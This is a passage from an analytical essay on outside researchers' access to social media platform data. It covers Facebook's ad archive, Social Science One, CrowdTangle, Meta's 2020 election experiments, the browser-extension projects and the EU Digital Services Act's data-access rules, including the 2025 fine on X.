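\text{precision}=\frac{32{,}487}{32{,}487+40{,}191}\approx 0.45, \qquad \text{recall}=\frac{32{,}487}{32{,}487+116{,}963}\approx 0.22
$$

The precision figure is an estimate that applies the error rate from a hand-labelled American sample worldwide. The recall figure probably overstates Facebook's performance, because the researchers counted missed ads only from pages that were clearly political. They could also track only pages with at least one ad in the political archive, so the audit omits advertisers that never declared a political ad and were never caught. The miss rate for clearly political pages was 0.85 per cent in the United States but reached about 45 per cent elsewhere.

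The archive is therefore good evidence of what declared advertisers did, especially in the United States, but it does not reliably show how much political advertising there was in many other countries. It is still online, although Meta stopped accepting political ads in the European Union in October 2025, citing a new EU law on political advertising.

### Social Science One and CrowdTangle

The political scientists Gary King and Nathaniel Persily founded Social Science One in 2018 to get academics access to Facebook's internal data without giving the company a veto over their results. Its main dataset arrived in 2020 after long delays. It covered about 38 million web links that people had shared publicly at least 100 times, with counts of how many users in different groups had viewed, clicked or shared each one. Facebook added random noise to the counts to hide what any particular person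 had done. The noise had little effect on the data for popular links but made less popular ones hard to study.

In 2021 Fabio Giglietto, a researcher at the University of Urbino, compared the dataset with a report that Facebook had just published on its most widely viewed content, and found that the figures did not match. Facebook then admitted that the dataset had left out about half of its American users, those whose political leanings it could not infer. The omission was especially damaging because it was not random. A researcher using the data to study how political Facebook's audience was would have missed the less political half. Facebook had added the noise deliberately to protect privacy, and had documented it, but it left out these users by mistake, and outsiders discovered this only because a second set of figures existed.

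CrowdTangle was much easier to use. Facebook bought the analytics company behind it in 2016 and offered the software free to newsrooms and later to academics. It showed how many reactions, comments and shares public posts were getting, almost in real time. From 2020 the *New York Times* journalist Kevin Roose used it to publish a daily list of the ten American link posts with the most engagement, and right-wing commentators often held most of the places.

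Facebook objected that engagement is not the same as reach, since a post that many people see may attract few comments. The objection was correct, but CrowdTangle did not show views, so its users could not answer it. Only Facebook could measure views and decide when to report them. It began to publish its own reports on views, including the one that Giglietto used. The *New York Times* then revealed that the company had shelved an earlier edition in which the most-viewed link was a news story about a doctor who died after a Covid vaccination.

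The company broke up the CrowdTangle team in 2021, stopped admitting new users in 2022 and closed the service on 14 August 2024, less than three months before the US presidential election. Its replacement, Meta Content Library, includes view counts, but researchers have to apply for access. Most commercial newsrooms are not eligible, so many of the journalists who had made CrowdTangle influential lost their source of data.

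### Experiments on the 2020 election

Meta's most ambitious programme let outside academics run experiments on Facebook and Instagram. Talia Stroud and Joshua Tucker, who led the academic side, chose 15 other researchers to study the 2020 US election with Meta's staff. The first four papers appeared in July 2023.

Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, studied whether Facebook traps people in political echo chambers. The company's software estimated each user's political leaning. From 24 September to 23 December 2020, the researchers moved posts from like-minded friends, groups and pages further down the feeds of a randomly chosen part of a sample of 23,377 consenting adults. Participants answered surveys before and during this period.

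The share of like-minded content fell to 36.2 per cent in the treated group and stayed at 53.7 per cent in the control group. Treated users also saw less uncivil language. But the researchers found no measurable effect on any of eight attitudes, including hostility to the other party and belief in false claims. The sample was large enough to rule out effects of more than 0.12 standard deviations in either direction, a small change by most standards.

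*How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment that replaced the usual ranking with a feed that showed the newest posts first. People spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political and untrustworthy content, but their polarisation and political knowledge did not change significantly. Another experiment removed reshared posts and also found no significant effect on polarisation.

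*A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) reports that 193,880 people accepted the invitation to join the reshares experiment, or 1.3 per cent of the 14.6 million who saw it. Participants in the control group spent 73 per cent more time on Facebook each day than the average monthly user. The researchers weighted the results by characteristics such as predicted ideology and number of friends, which can adjust only for differences they could measure.

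The experiments also changed only the participants' own feeds, so someone with a chronological feed still saw posts from friends whose feeds were algorithmic. If ranking affects politics by rewarding certain kinds of posts across the whole network, such an experiment would miss much of the effect. People's attitudes are also hard to change in the three months around a bitter election. The results are good evidence that these changes did little to these users' attitudes in that period. Meta's president of global affairs, Nick Clegg, went further and presented them as part of a growing body of research that found little evidence of harm from its platforms. The journal *Science*, which had published three of the papers, objected to this reading.

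### Independence by permission

Meta's *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) described the academics as having full operational and intellectual independence. The project had appointed Michael Wagner, a professor of journalism, as an outside observer, or rapporteur, to judge their independence. He attended more than 500 hours of meetings and conducted 41 interviews with Meta's researchers and the academics' staff. He concluded that the studies were rigorous and trustworthy but should not be a model for others, because they had "independence by permission from Meta".

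Wagner told Hendrix (2023), in *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*, that Meta paid for the research but did not pay the academics, who had the final say over analysis and wording. According to the University of Texas at Austin's *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms*, Meta could reject a study design only for legal, privacy or practical reasons. Yet Wagner reported that the company would not let the academics invent new kinds of feed, which might have shown whether Facebook could reduce polarisation.

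The academics also never held the raw data on individual users. They checked code and watched by screen share while Meta's researchers ran it. Former employees told Wagner that Meta's researchers would answer precise questions truthfully but were unlikely to volunteer information. For one paper, the academics asked for network data, which shows who is connected to whom, and understood the answer to be no. After the journal accepted the paper, a Meta researcher remarked that the academics could have used network data. Wagner could not tell whether this was concealment or a misunderstanding.

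Meta also influenced the order of publication. Its researchers recommended finishing the feed experiments first, and had told Wagner that they expected these to show the smallest effects. The recommendation had an innocent explanation, because these experiments were the quickest to analyse. Reports of null results appeared years before much of the other work. No single decision compromised a paper, but outside readers could not have detected any of these decisions from the papers alone.

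### The feed changed during the study

Wagner's account left open what feed the control group had seen. *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues, September 2024) pointed out that Meta had made 63 emergency changes to Facebook's feed around the election, which it called "break glass" measures. For much of the experiment, Guess and colleagues had therefore compared the chronological feed with an altered version of Facebook's normal feed.

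*We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures* (Jackson, 2024) describes twelve of the measures from a leaked congressional memo. Under one, Facebook reduced a post's distribution in proportion to its software's confidence that the post was hate speech or incitement, so a post rated 60 per cent likely to break the rules would lose 60 per cent of its distribution. Others demoted low-quality news publishers and posts with keywords about voter fraud. Meta removed some measures in late November and early December and restored them after the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021. The control condition therefore changed more than once during the experiment.

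Bagchi and colleagues measured the effect with Social Science One's dataset of links. Around the period of the measures, untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by about 24 per cent. Guess and colleagues had found 40.9 per cent less untrustworthy content in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one. Suppose that the emergency measures lowered the algorithmic feed's figure by 24 per cent and left the chronological feed alone. Without them, the gap would have been

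$$
1-\frac{1-0.409}{1-0.24}\approx 0.22,
$$

or about half as large. This calculation is only a rough guide. The two studies defined untrustworthy content differently, and nearly six weeks of the experiment came before election day. It does suggest that the emergency measures could explain a large part of the result without reversing it. Their effect on the attitude findings is harder to estimate, because no one measured attitudes under the ordinary feed.

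Meta replied that it had been forthcoming about the measures. Courthouse News' *Researchers question claim about Facebook news algorithm curbing election misinformation* reports Wagner's more qualified account, that the company had announced changes publicly but the research team had not widely discussed them. The researchers stood by their conclusions. They said they had compared the chronological feed with the algorithm in use at the time and had warned that a different algorithm might give different results. *Science* decided that no correction was necessary. Even if these accounts are all accurate, readers of the original paper had no way to know that the comparison feed had changed during the experiment. The exact timing and effects of most of the 63 measures remain unpublished.

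In *Scientific standards suffer from misrepresenting past work* (2025), González-Bailón and Lazer, who took part in the project, reject the charge that academics gave Meta control over the coding of variables. Their critics answer in *Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer* that relying on a platform's own classifiers makes findings hard to replicate. Nyhan and colleagues used Facebook's classifier for political leaning, but they also compared its predictions with participants' self-reports, a reasonable safeguard for that variable.

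By May 2025, six of a planned 17 papers had appeared. Another, *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, followed that month and found no detectable effect from removing political ads for six weeks. Jackson notes that Meta arranged no comparable partnership for the 2024 election.

### What volunteers' screens revealed

Independent projects had less data than Meta could provide, but they could choose their own questions. Ad Observer, a browser extension from New York University, copied the ads that volunteers saw on Facebook, along with the company's "Why am I seeing this ad?" explanations. Edelson and McCoy (2021), in *Crowdsourcing Security Research*, report that the extension logged tens of thousands of ads a day around the 2020 election. The team used it to study targeting, which the Ad Library did not then reveal, and found an undisclosed group trying to influence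 Democrats in swing states, as well as job ads that excluded women.

The German non-profit AlgorithmWatch studied Instagram in 2020 by comparing what 37 content creators posted with what volunteers who followed them saw. Photos of women in swimwear or underwear, or of bare-chested men, made up 21 per cent of the posts and 30 per cent of what appeared in the volunteers' feeds. Facebook called the research flawed. The comparison is better than a count of feed content alone because it accounts for what creators chose to post. However, it cannot show whether Instagram favoured bare skin directly or favoured popular posts, which often contained it.

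Citizen Browser, a project of the American news organisation The Markup, paid people to use a special desktop browser that recorded their Facebook feeds. Facebook had told Congress that it would stop recommending political groups, and The Markup (2021) found that it was still doing so. A small, unrepresentative panel is enough to show this, because even a few recommendations disprove a claim that there are none, but it would be much less reliable for estimating how many Americans received such recommendations.

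Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, asked volunteers to report YouTube videos they regretted watching. In its 2021 study, 71 per cent of the reported videos had come from YouTube's recommendations. People concerned about recommendations were more likely to join, and volunteers decided for themselves what counted as regrettable, so the figure is weak evidence about ordinary viewing. Mozilla's 2022 study had a stronger design because it randomly assigned volunteers to different YouTube controls and compared the recommendations that followed. The "Not interested" button prevented only about 11 per cent of unwanted recommendations, and "Don't recommend channel" about 43 per cent. Random assignment made the comparison fair among the volunteers, though they were not typical users.

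The Australian Ad Observatory, based at a national research centre on automated decision-making, collected more than 700,000 sightings of Facebook ads. Nicholas Carah and colleagues drew on this work in their 2024 paper *Observing "tuned" advertising on digital platforms*. They argue that advertising now involves more than sending a fixed message to a chosen audience, because the platform keeps adjusting which version of an ad reaches whom, and when, in response to how people behave. For example, someone who lingers on a drinks ad may then receive a run of similar ones. An archive like the Ad Library lists each of these ads separately, so studying the run as one person experienced it requires records of that person's ads over time.

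The five projects differed widely in size and in what later happened to them:

| Project | Participants | Likely skew | Later history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ad Observer | 17,000 downloads | Volunteers interested in political ads, on desktop browsers | Facebook disabled the team's accounts in 2021; the extension remained available |
| AlgorithmWatch | 26 in the first analysis, about 1,500 in all | Volunteers who followed selected creators | Ended in July 2021 under pressure from Facebook |
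| Citizen Browser | Planned panel of 1,200 | Paid Americans willing to use a special desktop browser | Ended |
| Mozilla's YouTube studies | 37,380 in 2021 and 22,722 in 2022 | People already concerned about recommendations | Mozilla's foundation closed its advocacy division in 2024 |
| Australian Ad Observatory | About 2,000 | Volunteers who used Facebook on a desktop computer | The team moved on to ads on phones |

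Researchers also tried data donation, in which users request their own records from a platform and share them. This avoids scraping, but the platform still decides what the records contain. Stravato Emes (2026) notes in *Why Better Platform Data Won't Show Regulators What They Need to See* that TikTok's exports were often bare lists of links, which became useless when the videos disappeared.

### Privacy and the NYU shutdown

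Facebook disabled the NYU team's accounts on 3 August 2021. Clark (2021) gave the company's case in *Research Cannot Be the Justification for Compromising People’s Privacy*, saying that the extension scraped data against Facebook's terms, evaded its detection systems, and collected information about people who had not installed it. Facebook had warned the team in 2020 and later offered it access to official data on the targeting of election ads. A spokesman compared the case to Cambridge Analytica, over which the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection regulator, had fined Facebook $5 billion.

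Cambridge Analytica gave Facebook a good reason for caution, because an academic's app had collected data about users' friends without their consent. Ad Observer differed from that app in what it collected. Its researchers told the Columbia Journalism Review that they had taken care not to collect names, user ID numbers or friend lists (*Facebook shuts down research, blames user privacy rules*). The non-consenting "users" in Facebook's complaint were advertisers, according to Tech Policy Press' *Facebook is eager to be the arbiter of truth about itself*, and their ads were already public. Mozilla had reviewed the extension's code before recommending it and found that it did not collect friends' posts.

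Clark's post also said that Facebook had acted "in line with" its privacy programme under an FTC order. Samuel Levine, the acting head of the FTC's consumer protection bureau, wrote to Mark Zuckerberg that the order did not require the shutdown and allowed exceptions for "good-faith research in the public interest". Facebook conceded that the violation was of its own terms. The official data it offered was not an adequate substitute, because it included only ads that Facebook had identified as political and so could not reveal the ones it had missed.

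The privacy argument was stronger against some other projects. AlgorithmWatch's extension copied posts by people who had not agreed to take part, and Citizen Browser recorded feeds that could include private posts by participants' friends. Both projects had safeguards, but a platform could reasonably ask for proof that they worked. Facebook told AlgorithmWatch that its project broke both the terms of service and European privacy law, and warned of "more formal engagement". The company later denied threatening to sue. AlgorithmWatch could not take the risk and deleted the data it had collected.

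However, privacy does not explain Meta's most consequential decisions about its own programmes. CrowdTangle showed only public posts, and a dated list of the 63 feed changes would contain no personal data. That list would also have done more to help readers judge the 2020 experiments than almost anything else Meta could have published. Concern for its reputation is a more plausible explanation for these decisions, although the evidence is circumstantial.

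### Company access and independent collection compared

Company data can cover far more people than independent collection. Nyhan and colleagues could describe what 231 million monthly American users saw, many more than any browser extension could reach. Yet the error in Social Science One's dataset and the ads missing from the Ad Library show that large datasets can have large gaps. Independent projects record what appeared on the screen, including personalised content, but only for their volunteers and mostly on desktop computers, although many people use social media on phones.

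Independent researchers can choose questions that a company would not welcome, but they often need company data as well. When Facebook acted against the NYU team, it also cut off the team's access to the Ad Library's data interface and CrowdTangle. An overseer who provokes a company by collecting data independently may therefore lose the official data too. Academics who keep to the terms of company programmes face little legal risk, while scrapers can face account bans and lawsuits. The NYU researchers had help from the Knight First Amendment Institute, but few small projects could count on such support.

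Neither the company programmes nor independent collection provided much continuity. Of the company programmes, only the Ad Library has continued in roughly its original form. Bagchi and colleagues reported in 2024 that Facebook had not updated the links dataset since 2022. NYU's extension survived the ban, but the public database built on it ended because of a funding shortfall, according to a notice that a user copied into Mozilla's *Reviews for Ad Observer*.

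Some researchers have since run experiments without the platform's cooperation. For *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues built a browser extension that reordered the posts volunteers saw on X. In a ten-day experiment with 1,256 people, increasing or reducing exposure to hostile partisan posts shifted feelings towards the opposing party by about two points on a 100-point scale. Tucker, who had co-led the academic side of the Meta project, and Allen welcomed this approach in *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media* (2025).

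In a separate study of X, reported in PsyPost's *X's feed algorithm shifts users' political opinions to the right*, researchers also worked without the company and found an effect on political attitudes. They suspected that first exposure to an algorithmic feed has lasting effects, for example on which accounts people follow. If so, turning the algorithm off for three months, as in the Meta experiment, would reveal little about its earlier effects.

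## Observability in the Digital Services Act, 2022 to 2026

When Facebook cut off the New York University researchers in 2021, no law obliged it to let them study its ads. The Digital Services Act (DSA), which the European Union adopted in 2022, requires companies to allow several kinds of outside observation. Its strictest rules apply to "very large" platforms and search engines, those with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, or about a tenth of the population. In *Digital Services Act*, Peers (2026) lists services run by Meta, X, Google, TikTok and Booking.com among them, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, added ChatGPT in August 2026. The Commission enforces these rules and can fine a company up to 6 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover.

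### Duties to explain and duties to provide data

The DSA's main disclosure rules combine duties to explain with duties to provide data.

| Article | What the company must provide | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | An explanation of each decision to restrict content | The affected user |
| 27 | The main parameters of its recommender systems | All users |
| 24(5) | A copy of each Article 17 explanation, without personal data | The public, through a Commission database |
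| 39 | An archive of all its ads | The public |
| 40(1) | Data needed to check compliance | The Commission and national regulators |
| 40(4) | Non-public data for an approved project | Vetted researchers |
| 40(12) | Data that is publicly accessible on the service | Eligible researchers, including journalists and civil society groups |

Articles 17 and 27 contain the explanation duties. Under Article 27, a video site must state in its terms and conditions which criteria matter most in its recommendations, and why. Leerssen expects little from this, because a text simple enough for every user cannot include much detail about how the ranking works. Article 17 covers removals, demotions, demonetisation and other restrictions. The company must tell the affected user, in a "statement of reasons", which facts and rule it relied on, whether it used software in the decision, and how to appeal.

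Leerssen points out that the main purpose of Article 17 statements is to justify a decision, so that the user has something definite to contest in an appeal or in court. A statement can do that even if it describes the algorithm poorly, so Article 17 should not be judged only by how accurate these descriptions are.

Under Article 24(5), platforms must also send these statements to the Commission, which publishes them in a machine-readable database. By early 2024, the database held more than 4 billion statements. Each statement explains to a user why a post disappeared, and the database also lets outsiders count how often each platform reports restricting a given kind of content and see whether that number jumps in a particular month.

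Article 39 requires very large services to keep an archive of every ad they show, recording each ad's content, who paid for it, the audience it reached and its main targeting criteria. Because the archive covers all ads, it avoids the classification errors that left gaps in Facebook's Ad Library. It must also have an API and a search tool that handles several criteria at once.

Article 40(1) lets regulators order a company to supply data, such as records showing whether a video site recommends self-harm videos to teenagers. The data must be necessary to check compliance with the DSA, so this power works best once a regulator suspects that a company is breaking a particular rule. Researchers have more freedom to explore. Under Article 40, they can ask a company directly for data that is already public, or apply through a regulator for data that is not.

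### Privacy, purpose and scale

Leerssen's 2024 analysis identifies three tensions in these rules, and none of them has gone away.

Access to moderated content can conflict with privacy. To judge a moderation decision, an outsider needs to see the post, but the statement-of-reasons database does not link to it. If a platform reports that it demoted 10,000 posts for promoting self-harm, a researcher can count them but cannot check how many were stories about recovery. Leerssen would add links where the privacy interest is weak, as with fact-checks of political claims, and omit them in cases such as sexual images shared without consent. Links would be most useful for posts that stay online after a platform has labelled or demoted them.

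Many posts are harder to classify as public or private. A private group with a huge membership is effectively public, while a public account may have only a dozen followers, all friends of its owner. Article 40(12) covers data "publicly accessible in their online interface", which seems to set a technical test, but some platforms' research APIs include only accounts above a certain number of followers. This threshold protects obscure users but also hides posts from small accounts that a recommender showed to large audiences, which may be the most important posts for studying recommendations.

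The DSA does not define "data" either. Annabell (2026), in *Regulating a floating signifier*, argues that platforms take advantage of this by treating data as aggregated, anonymised figures in predefined sets. Such data suits statistical work much better than research that involves reading the posts.

Leerssen's second tension is between free inquiry and the purpose that the law sets for research. Both researcher routes are only for work that contributes to the "detection, identification and understanding of systemic risks in the Union". The DSA's long list of such risks includes illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, elections, public health and minors. A study of self-harm videos fits easily, but a linguist's study of slang might not. Leerssen argues that the law should not treat observability "like a deputy sheriff", because research rarely produces direct evidence of a violation,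 and descriptive work with no obvious regulatory use often turns out to matter later.

Politics can also influence which risks are on the list. *The Politics of Risk in the Digital Services Act* notes that disinformation became one of the main systemic risks even though the articles on risk never mention it. Researchers, officials, journalists and campaigners worked for years to build a consensus that it was one, and groups with money, expertise and connections have the best chance of building the next consensus. If regulators read the purpose limit narrowly, it will restrict the wide range of questions that Rieder and Hofmann wanted outsiders to ask.

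The third tension is between interfaces that serve many people and requests that serve one project. A company can build an ad archive once and let thousands of people search it, but whoever designs the archive decides what goes into it. A tailored request can reach data that no interface contains, but somebody has to assess each request. Leerssen compares this to the choice between open-data laws, which require governments to publish standard datasets, and freedom-of-information laws, which require them to answer individual requests. For non-public data, the EU has mostly chosen individual requests.

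### A request for TikTok data

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) sets out the procedure for applying for access to non-public data. In *If at first you don't succeed*, Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) describe their team's attempt to use it on 28 October 2025, the day the application portal opened.

The team, two computer scientists and a legal scholar from two Dutch universities, wanted to study how hidden influencer marketing and political livestreams on TikTok had affected Romania's 2024 presidential election. They asked for public posts that TikTok's research API did not deliver properly. They also asked for non-public material: records of videos reshared outside the platform, content that users had reported, and TikTok's internal guidelines for enforcing its rules.

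Every EU country has a regulator called a Digital Services Coordinator. Researchers may apply to their own country's coordinator, as this team did in the Netherlands, but only the coordinator in the country where the platform has its EU base can decide. For TikTok, as for most very large platforms, that is Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán. The Dutch assessment was a non-binding opinion, and the whole procedure took place under Irish law.

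The deciding coordinator has 80 working days, which it can extend if it gives reasons. It checks that applicants belong to a research organisation, have no commercial interest in the project, disclose their funding and will publish their results free of charge. They must also show that they need the data they request and can keep it safe.

The Irish regulator rejected the application on 19 February 2026. The team had failed on five of seven points: their status as researchers, their independence, their security arrangements, their reasons for wanting this data over this period, and their plan for publishing results without exposing personal data. The failure on status was the most avoidable, because all three worked full time at universities but their supporting documents were not in an official language of the Irish authority.

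Goanta and Iamnitchi mostly blame themselves, because they prepared the application like a grant proposal when it was the first step in a legal procedure that a company could challenge in court. They advise others to involve the university's lawyers, data protection officer and security staff from the start. They also applied before the Irish regulator had published its guidance, so their experience is limited evidence of later applicants' chances. But it suggests that small institutions will struggle, which strengthens Rieder and Hofmann's argument for shared centres of expertise.

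If the application had succeeded, the Irish regulator would have sent TikTok a "reasoned request" specifying the data, the deadline and the method of access. The regulator can have the company transfer the data, or it can require a secure environment where researchers run their analyses but cannot take the data away. Companies must publish catalogues of the data they hold, but researchers can also ask for data not listed there.

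The regulation's examples of data that researchers might request go well beyond what company programmes offered in the previous decade. They include individual users' histories of what they saw and how they reacted, which could establish how often teenagers received self-harm videos. They also include the results of experiments on new features and the kind of changelog for moderation systems that readers of the 2020 election experiments lacked.

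TikTok could then have asked the regulator to amend the request. The DSA gives a company 15 days to do this and allows two grounds. One is that the company does not have access to the data, for example because of encryption. The other is that giving access would create significant vulnerabilities in the security of its service or in the protection of confidential information, especially trade secrets. The company must also propose another way to meet the request.

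The regulator has 15 days to decide. It must consider whether the company has substantiated the danger, how likely and serious the harm would be, and whether the chosen method of access already deals with it. According to the European Commission, commercial considerations are not an automatic reason to refuse, but they may justify a more secure method.

A company that disagrees with the outcome has five working days to ask for mediation, at its own expense. The regulator does not have to take part. If it does, the two sides have 20 working days to appoint a mediator and start, and the mediation can last up to 40. If they fail to agree, the regulator's decision stands. The working days add up to $80+5+20+40=145$, or 29 weeks, and the two 15-day periods add about four weeks. Even without extensions or court proceedings, a request can therefore take about 33 weeks, which is too slow for studying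 an election while it is under way.

Once access begins, the company must supply the codebooks and changelogs that researchers need to understand the data. It cannot restrict their analytical tools or impose its own deletion rules unless the request includes such terms. The academics in Meta's 2020 election project had no comparable legal rights.

It is too early to tell how often researchers' applications will succeed. By 19 May 2026 the Digital Services Coordinators had received 49 applications, mostly for social media data, and were assessing them, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Matheson's *Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act*, a law firm note published after the February 2026 guidance, reports that the Irish regulator had not yet sent any company a reasoned request.

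Even when a request succeeds, Stravato Emes argues, platform data can show what a system did but not how it affected people. A log might record that a teenager received a run of videos about body image at 11 p.m., but it cannot show whether the teenager was in a harmful spiral or had deliberately searched for the videos. Stravato Emes proposes collecting short, frequent self-reports from users alongside the platform's records. These would help answer questions about harm, though the answers would depend on who volunteers, as they did for the browser extensions.

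### The fine on X

The rules on public data have produced much more enforcement. On 5 December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million in its first decision that a company had broken the DSA. The Commission found that X had deceived users with its paid blue checkmarks, kept an inadequate ad archive, and obstructed researchers' access to public data (Pingen, 2025, *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*). The obstruction accounted for €40 million of the fine.

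Outsiders learned the Commission's detailed reasoning when the Republican-led Judiciary Committee of the US House of Representatives, which had obtained the decision under subpoena, published a partly redacted copy in January 2026. The Commission must publish a version eventually, but *What the EU's X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced* (Fabbri, 2026) notes that the Commission applies a general presumption against disclosing the evidence it collects. The enforcement process is therefore hard to observe, although the DSA is meant to make platforms observable.

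Marsh and Seiling (2026) examined the published text in *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40*. Both have a stake in the outcome, since Marsh works for AlgorithmWatch, which X had refused data, and Seiling coordinates a project that tracks researchers' access. But the details come from the Commission's file. For five months after Article 40(12) took effect, X had no defined process for assessing applications and granted none. In May 2024 it accepted 4.7 per cent of applications. X mentioned only three employees assessing applications, all part-time. It often asked for more information on one point and then rejected the applicant on another.

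The decision also settles, for now, several questions that the DSA left open. A platform must give eligible researchers public data free of charge, and cannot refuse them only because they have no institution or live outside the EU. X had also read "systemic risk" very narrowly. Its reading would exclude, for example, a study that used posts about elections in ten countries, three of them in the EU, to find out how foreign governments try to influence voters. X would object that the study covers non-EU countries and examines what bad actors do on X rather than how X itself works. The Commission held that research may cover how people use a platform, and may include other countries where this helps to explain risks in the EU. This removes much of Leerssen's worry about the purpose limit, at least for public data.

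The Commission's most important finding may be that a contractual ban on independent data collection is "in direct contradiction" with Article 40(12). Eligible researchers may scrape public data without asking the platform first, although the platform can block them until they show that they qualify. Facebook's terms-of-service argument against Ad Observer and AlgorithmWatch would now be much weaker in the EU for public data, though it might still hold for posts that only a volunteer's friends can see.

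*X's Data Access Remedies Are a Win for Researchers* (Samuel, 2026) reports that X's first proposals for fixing the problems were inadequate. In July 2026 the Commission accepted a revised plan after clarifying several points, although the Board for Digital Services, which brings together the national coordinators, had advised that the plan as a whole was insufficient. The Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026) lists faster screening of applications, free access, a better ad archive with an API, and new terms that do not forbid eligible researchers to scrape. X has six months to carry out the plan and must then submit an independent audit.

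*What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access* (Bekavac and Palmieri, 2026) makes two good objections to the plan. X promises only to remove the contractual ban on scraping, so it could still block scrapers by technical means. X must also provide "appropriate volumes of data", but nobody has defined that phrase. Bekavac and Palmieri compared other platforms' research APIs with what users see and found large omissions, so a working application process can still lead to poor data. They want the auditor to compare X's API with what appears on users' screens. An audit that checked only for an application form, a fee waiver and a revised contract would miss such omissions.

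X has also asked the EU's General Court to annul the fine. *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (Cook and Chan, 2026) reports that the US Justice Department said on 24 September 2026 it had applied to support X in the case, and that the Commission replied it was ready to defend its decision. For now, the Commission's reading of Article 40(12) is the best guide to the law, but the court could overturn it.

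### Lawsuits by researchers and cases against other companies

Researchers have also gone to court for data themselves. Democracy Reporting International, a non-profit that monitors elections, and the Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte, a German civil rights group, sued X in Berlin for public data under Article 40(12). EU DisinfoLab, which studies disinformation, describes the case as one of the first private enforcement actions under the DSA and the first about data access. Tech Policy Press reported in March 2026 that the researchers won. A lawsuit lets researchers pursue the data they need for their own project without waiting for the Commission, which took about two years to investigate X. But Peers notes that the EU courts have not clarified whether private parties can enforce the DSA this way, so courts in other countries might not allow it.

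On 24 October 2025 the Commission also announced preliminary findings that Meta and TikTok had failed to give researchers adequate access to public data, as MLex's *Meta and TikTok failed in DSA duties* (2025) reports. RPC's *Commission presses platforms on appeals notice and action and transparency under DSA* adds that, in the Commission's view, burdensome procedures on Facebook, Instagram and TikTok had left researchers with partial or unreliable data. The findings are not final, and the companies can respond to them. The Commission's May 2026 list of its enforcement on researcher access included binding commitments from AliExpress and the decision against X, but no final decision on Meta or TikTok. TikTok had settled a case about its ad archive in December 2025 by promising to bring the archive into line with the DSA.

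Other companies besides X also resisted. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, and others asked each platform for its 1,000 most-viewed posts, deliberately choosing the easiest request they could think of. Every platform refused, according to Tech Policy Press' *EU's X Fine Isn't a Threat to Free Speech*. This is the campaigners' own account, and it does not include the companies' reasons. Still, a list of posts that millions of people have already seen raises few privacy concerns, and a platform that counts views could easily produce it.

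### Trade secrets, security and privacy

Companies have reasonable objections to some of these duties. An ad archive can show competitors how a retailer's customers advertise. Internal data on ranking could help spammers, and the harm from a badly protected copy of people's viewing histories could far outweigh the benefits of most studies.

Amazon took the confidentiality objection to court by challenging its designation as a very large platform. In September 2023 it obtained a temporary suspension of its duty to publish an ad archive, but the EU's highest court lifted the suspension in March 2024, as The Star's *Amazon loses court fight to suspend EU tech rules' ad clause* (2024) reports. The General Court dismissed the main case on 19 November 2025, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *DSA* (2025). The General Court accepted that ad transparency and researcher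 access interfere with the protection of confidential information, but found the interference proportionate because the duties serve to prevent systemic risks. Amazon's appeal was still pending in October 2026.

Bekavac and Palmieri reply that X could hardly claim its public data was too sensitive for researchers, since it sold equivalent access to anyone who paid $5,000 a month. This argument is convincing for public data, but it does not extend to data that no company sells, such as individual viewing histories or the results of internal experiments. For that data, the vetting procedure is a better answer, because the regulator can respond to a real danger by requiring a secure environment instead of refusing access.

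Privacy is the hardest of the three objections to answer. The Cambridge Analytica case showed that a university post does not guarantee that a researcher will protect personal data. That makes the strict Irish decision on the TikTok request look more sensible, and Goanta and Iamnitchi say that as citizens they would want strict safeguards too. But they also point out that if nobody outside the team may see the data, peer reviewers cannot check the findings and other researchers cannot repeat the work. Readers must then trust the researchers, as they had to with the Meta experiments.

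### American objections

American critics object to the DSA on different grounds. The House Judiciary Committee called the decision against X the EU's "secret censorship decision" and complained that researchers wanted "coveted" internal data. Marsh and Seiling reply that the case concerned only data already public on X. None of the three breaches was a failure to remove content, so it is wrong to call this fine censorship.

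A better version of the objection is that if researchers keep publishing evidence of "risks to civic discourse", officials may press platforms to remove lawful posts. *The Politics of Risk in the Digital Services Act* gives the example of Thierry Breton, then the responsible commissioner, who publicly urged platforms early in the Gaza war to remove more disinformation and Hamas-related content. Civil society groups objected that this encouraged the suppression of political speech. Access to data can increase such pressure, but it can also expose it, because the DSA counts harm to fundamental rights as a systemic risk and researchers could use Article 40 to study whether platforms remove too much.

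In the United States, compelled disclosure also faces a constitutional obstacle. A 2022 California law required large social media companies to report to the state how they defined and moderated categories such as hate speech and disinformation. X sued, and in *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024) a federal appeals court found that this requirement probably violated the First Amendment because it compelled companies to state their opinions on contested subjects. California later agreed in a settlement not to enforce the requirement.

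The ruling affects explanation more than observability. One of the narrower alternatives the court suggested was for a company to disclose a sample of removed posts without saying why it removed them. Listing posts or ads does not require a company to define hate speech, so a data access requirement might survive a court challenge even though California's reporting requirement did not. American courts have not settled the question, though, and companies would certainly contest such a requirement.

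The Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, which senators from both parties first proposed in 2021, would have created an American version of the vetted researcher route, with the National Science Foundation reviewing projects, but the bill has stalled in Congress. American researchers can use Article 40(12) from abroad, because the Commission found in its decision against X that a researcher's location does not matter. Their research must contribute to understanding risks in the EU, however, so the article gives them no right to data for a study purely about American elections.

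## What the mandated data reveal and omit, 2023 to 2026

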